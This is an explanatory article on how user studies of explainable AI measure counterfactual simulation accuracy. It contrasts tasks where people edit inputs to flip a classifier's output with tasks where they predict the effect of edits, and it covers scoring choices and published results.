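# How to measure counterfactual simulation accuracy in user studies of explainable AI

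## Testing whether people can predict a model

Counterfactual simulation accuracy measures how well a person can work out what would change an AI system's output. It is used in research on explainable AI, which develops ways to show people why a system produced a given output. In a typical study, a participant sees one input, such as a loan application, along with the system's decision to reject it and often an explanation. The participant tries to edit the application so that the system will approve it. The researcher then runs the edited version through the system, and the score is the share of edits that succeed. Researchers take a high score as a sign that the participant understands how the system behaves, but the strength of that evidence depends on the study's design, and designs vary considerably.

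### Classifiers and explanations

The AI system in such a study (the model, from here on) is usually a classifier, which takes a description of a case and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) uses the example of Alice, who asks a bank for a mortgage. The bank's classifier takes in her income, credit score, education and age, and outputs one of two classes, approve or reject. A learning algorithm, not a programmer, creates the rule that connects these attributes to the class by fitting it to past cases with recorded outcomes.

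Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built a working model of this sort for an experiment with 288 people. It is a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree classifies the application using its own series of questions about the attributes, and the forest combines the results. They trained the forest on 80% of a public set of 614 loan requests, using eleven attributes. On the remaining 20%, its predictions matched the recorded outcome about 83% of the time.

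A classifier usually outputs a confidence along with the predicted class. This number expresses how certain the prediction is, and it is most often the probability that the model assigns to the class. (Cau and Spano instead derived it from a measure of the model's uncertainty and put it on a scale from 0 to 100.) A small change to an application will often turn a rejection at 51% into an approval, while a rejection at 99% tends to need a larger change. High confidence doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct. Cau and Spano picked eight applications for the main part of their experiment, and the model got three of them wrong, two with high confidence.

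An explanation is whatever else the participant sees about how the output came about. For a case like Alice's, or for a model that reads text, the common kinds are these:

- Feature weights give each attribute a number for how far it pushed the output towards approval or rejection.
- Rules and decision trees set out conditions, such as "if the credit score is below this threshold, reject".
- Highlighted words mark the parts of a text that did most to produce the output.
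- Similar examples are other cases close to this one, with the model's output for each.
- Counterfactual explanations present a changed version of the case that would have received a different output.

Some explanations are more useful than others to a person who wants a different decision. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) point out in *Rules or Weights?* that weights tell people which attributes matter most but leave them to work out how to change the result, whereas a rule states the threshold at which the result changes. However, in their experiment, weights helped more with a model of wine quality, whose output is fairly linear in the attributes, and rules helped more with a model of mushrooms, whose output is not.

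### Asking people and testing them

The easiest way to find out whether an explanation works is to ask the people who read it, but researchers rarely do even that. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128, or 0.7%, that evaluated an explanation method with people. They searched for words in titles and abstracts, so they must have missed some studies, but they note that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. In many of the 128, researchers asked participants little more than whether the system seemed explainable.

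People can be satisfied with an explanation that has taught them nothing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction*. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which someone should start claiming US Social Security benefits, and took the correct answers from an online calculator. Participants practised on ten scenarios, then did ten more without help. During practice, a third received no explanations. Another third received "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but add no information, such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefit in the long run. The rest received useful explanations, such as that this person will live long and should therefore file late to get larger monthly payments.

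On the test, participants who had received useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 years for those who had received empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had received none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. The difference between useful explanations and none was significant in the bonuses participants earned for accuracy, but fell just short of significance in the errors themselves. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the software agent that supplied them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

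Participants' ratings of the practice session did track their performance, whichever explanations they had read. Researchers using a questionnaire might therefore have identified the people who were doing well without learning which explanations had helped them. The same team had found a similar pattern in an earlier study with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), where useful explanations raised performance but survey answers showed no significant differences.

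In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), how well people felt they could predict a classifier had almost no correlation with how well they actually predicted it (0.05 across participants). The study showed 200 people a classifier that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, let them study 20 examples, and asked them to predict its output for new sentences. Its questionnaire asked about predictability rather than satisfaction, with items such as whether the respondent can tell which responses the system will likely give.

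The same study showed people the importance of each word as either a coloured heatmap or a bar chart. People who saw the heatmap felt better able to predict the classifier, but they predicted it no better. When Schuff and colleagues made the classifier partly random, people's predictions got worse, but they felt it was just as predictable. There were only 25 people in each condition, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of one display over the other. The feeling of predictability was still some evidence of predictive ability. After the researchers controlled for trust and several other factors, people who found the classifier more predictable did predict it somewhat better, while people who trusted it more did worse. But the researchers could not have told from the questionnaire alone which explanation had taught people anything.

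The questionnaires are still worth keeping, since a person who finds an explanation baffling may never use it. But a test of whether the explanation helps people do a task is worth adding.

### Simulatability and forward simulation

These tests try to measure simulatability, a term with two senses. In the stricter sense, from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Whether a model qualifies depends mostly on its size. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many attributes may be less simulatable in this sense than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this sense to sort models by transparency.

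User studies generally use a looser sense of simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) defines a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The person can do this by arithmetic or from a rough idea of what matters. This definition can therefore be applied to a forest of 100 trees that nobody could work through by hand, and the result can depend on what explanation the person has seen.

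The most direct test is forward simulation. The participant sees an input *x*, and perhaps an explanation, and predicts the model's output *f*(*x*). In Alice's case, the participant would predict whether the bank's classifier approves her application.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of counterfactual simulation

Both forward and counterfactual simulation owe their usual definitions to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They were trying to replace a habit of judging interpretability by a sense that "you'll know it when you see it". Interpretability, in their definition, is the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they divided the ways of evaluating it according to who takes part and what they do:

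- Application-grounded evaluation puts real people on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the model's help.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formal stand-in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few attributes a model uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list counterfactual simulation as a human-grounded test, along with forward simulation and a test in which people choose the better of two explanations. In counterfactual simulation, people receive an explanation, an input and an output, and have to say "what must be changed to change the method's prediction to a desired output". The definition also includes "related variants", and later researchers have used different versions of the test. In some studies the participant makes the change, and in others the researcher makes it and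 the participant predicts the result.

A human-grounded test needs no experts and no working application, so it suits a researcher who wants to know about the quality of an explanation in general. A good result may not carry over to a loan officer at work, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the link between simplified tasks and real ones as an open problem. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution methods, which include feature weights, with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios, and found that how much the methods helped varied widely between scenarios.

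Counterfactual simulation also requires participants to reason in the opposite direction from forward simulation. To predict whether the bank will approve Alice, a participant can reason from her attributes to the output. To get Alice approved, the participant has to reason back from the output to an attribute, a direction and an amount. Rawshan and colleagues gave both tasks to 340 people and found lower accuracy on the counterfactual one, which they attributed to this reversal. The chance of guessing correctly differs between the tasks, so reasoning may not account for all of the raw difference in accuracy, but the explanation fits what the tasks require.

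### Counterfactual explanation and counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation is easily confused with counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation is given to the person. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced the idea with the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because of an income of £30,000 and is told, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." Ideally, they write, such a statement should change the attributes as little as possible. Verma and colleagues treat finding a counterfactual explanation as an optimisation problem, where the solution is the input *x*′ that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) from the original input *x*, subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′, where *y*′ is the desired output. An algorithm can solve this by running the model on many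 candidates.

In counterfactual simulation, the person has to find a change to the input that would change the model's output, normally without being able to run the model. The applicant has to come up with a figure that would change the decision, rather than being given the £45,000 figure in an explanation.

A study can use counterfactual explanations without counterfactual simulation, or the reverse. *iFlip* (2026) had participants read computer-generated counterfactual explanations of text classifiers and rate their quality, but the participants did no simulation. Hase and Bansal used both. One of their explanation methods shows a series of small edits that turn the original input into one with a different output, which makes it a counterfactual explanation. They tested this method by counterfactual simulation with a different kind of edit. Accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points,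 far too little to distinguish from no effect in a sample of that size.

### The model's output as the right answer

In every form of simulation, the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim define forward simulation as simulating the model's output "regardless of the true output". For example, the restaurant classifier in the study by Schuff and colleagues labels both "Average food at best." and "Wasn't good..." as positive. Any competent reader would call both negative, but a participant who predicted that the classifier would do the same would be wrong.

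Researchers have to tell participants to predict the model's output rather than the correct answer, because people do not find this obvious. The instructions in *iFlip* say that a change in prediction refers to the label the model predicts, not the true label. The same rule applies when the model is a language model that answers questions in words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the correct answer to an altered question as the answer the same language model gives, so if the model gets a fact wrong, the predictor has to predict that error. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the test to language models' explanations of their own answers, with both people and other language models as predictors.

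The rule separates simulation from the many experiments that ask whether AI helps people make better decisions. Cau and Spano ran one of those experiments. They scored participants against the true outcome of each loan because they wanted to know whether people would accept good advice and reject bad advice. One of their eight applications deserved approval, but the model rejected it with high confidence. Participants who answered "reject" were wrong, though a forward simulation test would have counted that answer as correct because it matched the model's output.

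## Making an edit versus predicting the effect of one

"Counterfactual simulation" refers to both an editing task, in which the participant makes a change, and an edit-prediction task, in which the researcher makes the change and the participant predicts the result. A person can be good at one task and poor at the other.

### The two tasks

Both tasks start from a case *x*, the model's output *f*(*x*) and, in some conditions, an explanation.

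| | Editing task | Edit-prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| The participant sees | *x*, *f*(*x*), sometimes an explanation | *x*, *f*(*x*), the edited case *x*′, sometimes an explanation |
| The participant produces | an edited case *x*′ | a prediction of *f*(*x*′) |
| The answer is correct if | *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*), or equals an output the researcher asked for | the prediction equals *f*(*x*′) |
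| Accuracy is | the share of trials in which the edit flips the model's prediction | the share of predictions that are correct |

Suppose a bank's classifier has rejected Alice's mortgage application, which lists a credit score of 610. In the editing task, a participant might raise the score to 700, and succeeds if the classifier approves the new application. In the edit-prediction task, the researcher shows the participant a copy of the application with a score of 640 and asks what the classifier will do. The correct answer may well be that it still rejects Alice, whereas in the editing task an edit that doesn't change the output is always a failure.

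Rawshan and colleagues formally define the editing task in nearly the same way, except that their participants could change only one attribute. With two classes, any edit that changes the output also produces the desired output, but with three or more it may not, so the researcher has to specify which result counts as a success.

People who use AI systems ask both kinds of question. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of such questions and discussed it with 20 designers of AI products. One type is "What if", and another is "How to be that", meaning what would have to change for this case to get a different prediction. A refused applicant usually wants to know how to be approved, which is the question in the editing task. In an example from *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), a defence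 attorney might want to know how a small change in a client's details would affect a risk score, which is the question in the edit-prediction task.

### Why Hase and Bansal replaced the editing task

The original proposal was to have people edit inputs. Hase and Bansal chose to have people predict the model's behaviour on edited inputs instead, because this is "more scalable than soliciting creative responses". They don't elaborate, but the advantage is clear when the inputs are texts, because every edit a participant writes is a new text that may break the task's rules. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had people edit hotel reviews and then had to check by hand whether the edits changed the reviewer's experience of the hotel. In the prediction task, the researcher prepares the edits once, knows the right answers in advance, can give everyone the same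 items and can decide how many of the edits flip the output.

The price is that participants no longer have to think of a change.

Hase and Bansal also wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured counterfactual simulatability for machine learning models. They overlooked Slack and colleagues, who a year earlier had asked 1,000 people for a model's output on a slightly altered input. Hase and Bansal added a comparison of the same people's predictions with and without explanations.

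### What their participants did

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten took a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation, and after a few exclusions there were 39 tests. Some tests used one-sentence film reviews, which a neural network labels as positive or negative. The others used personal records, from which another network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

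A program made the edits. In the records, it changed one to three randomly chosen attributes to random new values. In the reviews, it replaced up to five words, where possible, with words that a standard language resource lists as similar. It generated 10,000 edited versions of each case, ran them through the model and picked one at random from those with the output the researchers needed. Half of the edits kept the original prediction and half flipped it, and the researchers checked beforehand that participants understood this. A participant who guessed at random or always answered "no change" would therefore score about 50%.

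In the first round, participants saw 16 or 32 cases, each with the true label, the model's prediction and an edited version, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they repeated the task on the same cases with an explanation of the model's prediction for the original. The explanation did not cover the edited version, so it could not reveal the answer.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations. But no group did the second round without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same items again.

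Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the case and shows the weights of five words or attributes.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network very probably makes the same prediction.
- Decision Boundary is the series of small edits described earlier.
- Prototype shows a similar example that the model has stored, along with the words or attributes that matter most to the similarity.
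- Composite combines the other four.

### What they found

Before seeing any explanations, participants correctly predicted the output for the edited case 63.1% of the time. The table shows how much this accuracy changed in the second round, across 1,063 responses in total.

| Explanation | Responses | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 179 | +5.3 | −5.3 to +15.8 | .309 |
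| Anchor | 197 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 | .140 |
| Prototype | 192 | +9.5 | +1.0 to +18.1 | .032 |
| Decision Boundary | 207 | +2.5 | −9.1 to +14.1 | .667 |
| Composite | 288 | +7.4 | −2.0 to +16.7 | .122 |

Only Prototype had a statistically significant effect, and its interval runs from almost nothing to a very large benefit. If none of the five methods worked and the tests were independent, at least one would still have a *p* below .05 about 23% of the time. The usual correction for five comparisons would require a *p* below .01, which Prototype doesn't reach.

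The experiment also can't show that Prototype is better than the other four methods, since all five intervals overlap heavily. It can't show that those four are useless either, since Anchor, for example, might still raise accuracy by 13 points. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously because the intervals are wide.

Another complication is that Prototype is itself a classifier and draws its explanations from its own workings, while LIME can explain an existing model. A good result for Prototype therefore partly reflects the use of a different model, though Prototype's accuracy was close to that of the ordinary networks.

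In the forward simulation test, accuracy with Prototype fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the case. In their forward test, participants studied the explanations first and then predicted from memory, so the two tests differed in more than the question participants answered.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the records was almost the same. A modest relationship is still possible, as Hase and Bansal point out, but a researcher could have learned little about accuracy from the ratings alone.

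Some items were strange. One review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model's prediction changed from positive to negative. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct. Anchor's rule for the original review was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive prediction very likely, but the edit had removed that word, and the rule doesn't apply to reviews without it. Someone doing the editing task might have found the same rule more useful, since it suggests which word to remove first.

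Hase and Bansal accept that no real review would use words like "devoid events". They kept these items because the model gives a prediction for any input, and they wanted to cover all of its possible behaviour. That is a reasonable aim, but hardly anyone trying to get a negative prediction would think of writing "devoid events", so people's scores on this test depend partly on edits they would never make themselves.

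### Asking only whether the output will change

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) used a version of edit prediction with a simpler question. The model in the study classifies photos by whether they contain a bus or a train. Participants saw a photo, the model's output for it, and a copy of the photo with a large blurred rectangle in a random place. They had to say whether the model's output for the copy would be different. The researchers presented this as a practical problem for a company whose cameras might be affected by bad weather or wear.

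When there are only two classes, predicting whether an edit will change the model's output is the same as predicting the new output, because the participant already knows the old one. With more classes, predicting whether the output will change is easier than predicting the new output, because a participant can be right about the change without knowing which class will result.

Im and colleagues recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning, excluded one, and divided the rest among seven conditions. Everyone studied 32 example pairs with the model's outputs and then answered 12 questions. The group without explanations got 56.9% right. The other six groups saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photo that matter most to the output, either during the examples only or during the questions as well. Their accuracy ranged from 54.2% to 68.1%, and none differed significantly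 from the group without explanations. With about six people per group, the study could have detected only a very large benefit.

The researchers designed one of the three kinds of map, an "oracle", to reveal a simple pattern in the model's behaviour. If the model detected no bus or train in the original photo, blurring did not change its output. Of the participants who saw no explanations, 83% mentioned this pattern when they described the model afterwards, compared with 12.5% of those who saw ordinary saliency maps. The groups are tiny, but the ordinary maps may have drawn attention away from the pattern.

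About half of the photos contained no bus or train, and anyone who had noticed the pattern could easily answer "no change" for nearly all of those. An editing task on the same photos would have been impossible, since no amount of blurring would make the model detect a bus.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked similar questions without a trained model. They wrote sets of rules by hand about which foods or medicines suit imaginary aliens. Participants saw a recommendation and a change to one fact about the alien, and said whether the change would affect the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation. This tests how well people can apply rules in front of them, but not whether the rules describe another system well.

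A multiple-choice version is harder to classify. In a questionnaire described in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), participants see a short sequence of student actions and the model's label for it. They then choose which one of the listed additions and removals would change the label. The answer is an edit, as in the editing task, but participants don't have to think of it themselves. They can find it by predicting the effect of each option.

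### Two imagined participants

Suppose Ruth knows only that the bank's classifier approves anyone with the highest possible credit score and rejects anyone with the lowest. If the researcher allows such large changes, she can score 100% on the editing task by moving the credit score to the top or bottom of the scale every time.

In the edit-prediction task, a program changes attributes at random. Say that Ruth's one fact settles the answer for a tenth of these edits. She gets those right and guesses the rest, and if half of the edits flip the output, her expected accuracy is

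0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

This is so close to 50% that a study with a few dozen items would probably not be enough to distinguish her from someone who knows nothing.

Whether Ruth understands the model depends on what the understanding is for. Arora and colleagues treat knowledge like hers as a reason to use editing tasks, arguing that people who don't grasp how factors combine to produce an output may still learn a few associations they can use when they edit. That is real knowledge, and an applicant who wants a loan may need only one way to get it. But it would not help Ruth predict what happens when Alice's income falls, and an applicant can't simply adopt a perfect credit score.

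Tom has the opposite problem. He predicts correctly 90% of the time whether an edit will flip the output, both for edits that do and for edits that don't, so he scores 90% in the edit-prediction task. In the editing task he doesn't know where to begin, so he thinks of edits one at a time, judges each one and submits the first that he believes will work.

Suppose that only 5% of the edits he thinks of would flip the output. Out of 1,000 edits, 50 would work, and he would recognise 45 of them. He would also wrongly accept 95 of the 950 that would not work. Of the 140 edits he would be willing to submit, only 45 would flip the output, so his accuracy in the editing task would be about 32%.

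If half the edits he thought of would work, the same calculation gives 90%, and the gap between the tasks disappears. The 5% is invented, but the edits people think of may not flip the output half the time. The split was even in Hase and Bansal's test because of how the researchers chose the edits.

To judge edits so well, Tom probably has to know which attributes matter, and this knowledge would help him think of better edits to some extent. But it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to come up with one. A participant can see that "devoid" makes a review sound more negative without ever having thought of the word.

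Trying out edits in one's head also takes time. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that make recommendations to groups, counterfactual questions took people 112 to 114 seconds on average, depending on the explanation, while plain simulation questions took 48 to 59 seconds. The researchers suggest that the counterfactual questions required several simulations in a row. Under a time limit, Tom might get through only a few candidates.

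### Evidence from people operating simple systems

Psychologists have found people like Ruth in experiments unrelated to explainable AI. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control computer-simulated systems. With practice they got better at controlling the systems, but no better at answering questions about them.

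*Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge* (1995) offers a simple explanation for such results. People who are good at controlling a system see fewer of the ways it can move from one state to another, so they can answer fewer questions about these moves. Similarly, once Ruth has an edit that always works, she has little reason to try others.

*Prediction, Explanation, and Control* (Tikhonov and DeDeo, 2023) compares the two tasks more directly. Participants exchanged emojis with a simple chatbot whose reply depended on its own last message and on which of two emojis the participant sent. After 45 exchanges, some participants predicted the chatbot's next message. Others chose the message most likely to produce a particular reply, which is closer to the editing task. Both groups picked from two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

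When people could see the whole exchange, those who had to produce a reply with the harder of two chatbots were right 69% of the time, and those who had to predict one were right 49% of the time. With the easier chatbot, the figures were 79% and 74%, and the difference was not significant.

These figures come from different people, so they don't show that any one person had the first skill and lacked the second. Tikhonov and DeDeo acknowledge that the 45 exchanges may have been better practice for producing replies, because participants spent them choosing what to send. Picking one of two emojis is also very different from editing a loan application.

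In a later experiment, people trained to control the chatbot could also predict its behavior, and those who were better at one tended to be better at the other. The paper's abstract says that training in prediction did not carry over to control, but its results section reports that it did. Together, the experiments suggest that the two skills are related, but not closely enough for a researcher to measure one and assume the other.

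### Labelling the score

Accuracy in the editing task reflects how often participants can find at least one edit that works. Accuracy in the edit-prediction task is an average over edits the researcher chose, so it could change if the researcher chose different ones. There is still a case for using one name for both tasks, because the definition by Doshi-Velez and Kim allows variants. Someone who knew the model completely would also do perfectly on both, apart from cases that no permitted edit can flip, but participants in these studies know far less than that.

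A score of 60% can therefore mean different things in different tasks. In Hase and Bansal's test, it is ten points above chance. In an editing task, it could be impressive if very few edits flip the output, or poor if most do.

Researchers already group making an edit with predicting the effect of one. Rawshan and colleagues, reviewing whether rules or weights help people more, put Hase and Bansal's results and those of Arora and colleagues under "counterfactual prediction". They report that Hase and Bansal found no clear advantage for either, while Arora and colleagues found a benefit from weights. The studies differed in many ways, including that only Arora and colleagues had people make the edits.

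In research on language models, "counterfactual simulation" now usually means predicting the effect of an edit. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses "counterfactual simulatability" for a test in which people read a model's explanation of one answer and infer how the model would answer altered questions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the predictor answers once without the explanation and once with it, much as in Hase and Bansal's work. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* has "counterfactual simulatability" in its subtitle but describes its two-phase experiment as forward simulation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses the term for a question about whether a prediction will go up, go down or stay about the same.

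Researchers could remove most of this confusion with almost no extra work by labeling their results "editing accuracy" or "edit-prediction accuracy". For edit-prediction accuracy, they could also report how they made the edits and what share of them flipped the output. Researchers with the resources to run both tasks could give them to the same people with the same model to see whether their participants are more like Ruth or Tom.

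## Scoring an edit against the model's output

In the editing task, a trial scores 1 if the participant's edit changes the model's output and 0 if it doesn't. Counterfactual simulation accuracy is the average of these scores over *N* trials:

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)]

As before, *f* is the model, *x* is the original case and *x*′ is the edited one. 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a participant completes 40 trials and 14 of the edits flip the prediction, accuracy is 14/40, or 35%.

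The main difficulty is deciding what to put into the formula. This is hardest when the explanation is itself a small model that makes predictions, because an edit can then flip one model's prediction but not the other's.

### A loan example

Suppose a bank's model uses three attributes, each a whole number from 0 to 10: income (*I*), debt (*D*) and credit history (*H*). It approves a loan when

2*I* − *D* + *H* ≥ 8.

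An applicant has *I* = 3, *D* = 4 and *H* = 2. The sum is 6 − 4 + 2 = 4, so the model refuses the loan.

A participant who raises income to 5 brings the sum to 8, the model approves, and the trial scores 1. Lowering debt to 0 or raising credit history to 6 would also bring the sum to 8 and earn the same score. Raising income to 4 brings the sum to only 6 and scores 0, because the formula gives no partial credit for moving a useful attribute in the right direction.

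Participants don't normally see the model's own rule. Suppose this participant's explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the bank's, with the rule "approve if *I* ≥ 4". The participant raises income from 3 to 4, which satisfies the surrogate's rule, but the bank's model still refuses the loan. The edit fails even though the participant read and applied the explanation correctly.

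### From an edit to a score

To score a trial, the researcher records the edit, checks that the rules permit it, runs the edited case through the model and compares the new output with the original.

Recording is simple when each trial allows one edit, but some studies allow many. In the hotel review study by Arora and colleagues, participants saw the model's prediction change as they edited, and they made about 7.5 edits per review. A trial ended when the prediction flipped or after three minutes. The percentage of reviews they flipped therefore includes successes on later attempts, and it isn't comparable with the percentage from a study that allows only one. A researcher who saves every attempt can report both the share of first edits that flipped the prediction and the share of trials that ended in a flip.

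Researchers have to set the rules for edits before the study begins, and software can sometimes enforce them. Rawshan and colleagues had participants select one attribute and move a slider, so few forbidden edits were possible. It is harder to restrict edits to text. Arora and colleagues allowed participants to paraphrase a review or change irrelevant details, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but not to add that the staff was unfriendly. They discarded submissions that removed half of the original words, or in which the number of word changes exceeded 90% of the review's length, and then checked the rest by hand.

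If the researcher drops trials with forbidden edits, a participant who breaks the rules mainly on difficult cases gets a higher score, because the easy cases remain. Counting these trials as failures avoids this. Reporting how many there were is also useful, since a large number may mean that the instructions were unclear.

The model has to receive the value that the participant entered. The interface that Rawshan and colleagues used displayed rounded numbers, and they told participants in the tutorial that this might cause discrepancies. An edit that appears to be on a threshold may be slightly below it, so the researcher should score the stored value rather than the displayed one. The researcher should also run the original case through the same version of the model. Otherwise, a change caused by a software update could be mistaken for a successful edit.

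### Skipped trials

The denominator *N* can include every trial a participant was supposed to complete or only those in which they attempted an edit. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), which evaluates image-editing software, uses the second definition, dividing the number of flips by the number of cases for which the software attempted a counterfactual.

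Scoring only the attempted trials causes problems with people, who tend to skip what they find difficult. Suppose one participant attempts all 40 trials and succeeds on 16, while another skips 20 and succeeds on 12 of the rest. The second participant has the higher success rate on attempted trials (60% to 40%) but the lower rate on all trials (30% to 40%). If an explanation makes people more willing to try, scoring only attempted trials can make it look harmful when it is useful.

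The safer default is to count skipped trials as failures and report the number of skips separately. Trials lost to a technical fault can be left out if the fault was unrelated to the participant's study condition. No special rule is needed when a participant submits the case unchanged, because a deterministic model will give the same output and the trial will score 0.

Skipping can also affect who enters a study. Arora and colleagues gave candidates two practice reviews and removed those who skipped the editing altogether. This sensibly avoids paying people who won't do the task, but it means the results describe only people who were willing to edit.

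### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the researcher can accept any change of class or only a change to a target class *t*. In the second case, the score for a trial is 1[*f*(*x*′) = *t*].

Suppose the bank's model refers applications with a sum of 6 or 7 to a loan officer instead of refusing them. Raising the applicant's income from 3 to 4 now changes the output from "refuse" to "refer". The trial is a success if the participant's task was to change the output in any way, but a failure if the task was to get the loan approved.

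The study guidelines in *iFlip* include a similar example with news topics. Adding the word "sports" to a sentence about a company's quarterly profits changes the predicted topic from Business to Sports. If a researcher had asked for an edit that changes the prediction to World, this one would count as a failure. Adding the same word to a sentence about security and trade sanctions leaves the prediction at World.

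Requiring participants to reach a specific class usually makes the task harder, and it suits situations where people want a particular result, such as approval. Counting a change to any other class suits a researcher who only wants to know whether participants can tell what keeps the model's prediction from changing. The instructions have to match the scoring, because a participant told only to "change the output" has no reason to aim for approval.

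### Numerical outputs

The formula doesn't work when the model outputs a number, because almost any edit would count as a success. If the bank's model output the sum instead of a decision, raising the applicant's credit history from 2 to 3 would change the output from 4 to 5, and the trial would count as a success.

The researcher therefore has to specify how large a change counts as a success. They could set a threshold, such as a sum of at least 8, which turns the numeric output back into two classes. They could instead require a minimum change in a stated direction, such as an increase of at least 3. They could also ask for a value within a range, which tests whether participants can judge the size of an effect as well as its direction. Accuracy depends heavily on these choices, so the researcher should make them before anyone sees the data.

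Arora and colleagues also measured how much each edit reduced the classifier's confidence. This measure gives partial credit to edits that don't flip the prediction, but it is separate from accuracy.

### Models whose output varies

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it generates each word partly at random. A single run may therefore not be typical, which is a problem for any study that, like *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, treats the model's own answer as the correct one.

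The editing task has two outputs that can vary. Suppose a language model assesses loans and refuses a certain applicant in 80% of runs. If the researcher runs the identical application twice, the two decisions will differ with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

A participant who changed nothing would appear to flip the model's decision about a third of the time.

If the software allows it, the researcher can turn off the random choice of words. Otherwise, the researcher can run the original and edited cases many times each and compare their most common outputs. This works badly when the runs are almost evenly split. If the original case was usually denied, for example, 11 approvals out of 20 for the edited case would count as a flip. It may then be better to report how much the edit raised the share of approvals.

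A flip can also depend on accidents of training, even if the model always gives the same output for the same input. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* tests for this by training a second model to imitate the first, starting from different random weights, and counting how often the edited images also cross the second model's decision boundary. The same test could show which participants' edits barely worked. It shouldn't replace the main score, because participants were trying to change the output of the model they had studied.

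### Rules and weights in a study of 340 people

Rawshan and colleagues ran the largest experiment discussed here that applies the formula to people's edits of tabular data. They trained small neural networks on two public datasets, one of wines and one of mushrooms, using six attributes from each. On new cases, the wine model classified wines as high or low quality with 85.0% accuracy, and the mushroom model classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous with 78.2% accuracy. Participants saw the classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge of wine or mushrooms.

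The explanations were surrogates that described the whole model rather than a single prediction. One group saw the weights of a logistic regression and could multiply each attribute by its weight, add up the results and check whether the total was positive. Another group saw rules in the form of a decision tree, and a third saw either weights or rules, chosen at random on each trial. The explanations also varied in size, with two or three levels in the trees and three or six weights in the regressions, but size made no significant difference.

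The researchers recruited participants online and kept the 340 who passed a comprehension test. Another 300 failed it, so the results apply to people who could follow the interface fairly well. Each participant first completed 40 forward simulation trials and saw the model's actual prediction after each one. They then completed 40 editing trials, half with the explanation on the screen and half without. In each editing trial, they had to change exactly one attribute "just enough" to get the opposite prediction, and they weren't told whether they had succeeded.

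On wine, participants flipped the model's prediction in 43.6% of trials if they had weights, compared with 26.8% if they had rules (*p* < .001). On mushrooms, there was no significant difference between the explanations.

In forward simulation on the mushroom dataset, participants predicted the model's output correctly in 78.7% of trials when they could see the rules and 65.6% when they could see the weights. This advantage for rules didn't carry over to editing. On the wine dataset, participants who saw the rules predicted correctly in 74.8% of trials, so they could evidently follow a decision tree, but when they had to change the output, roughly three out of four edits failed.

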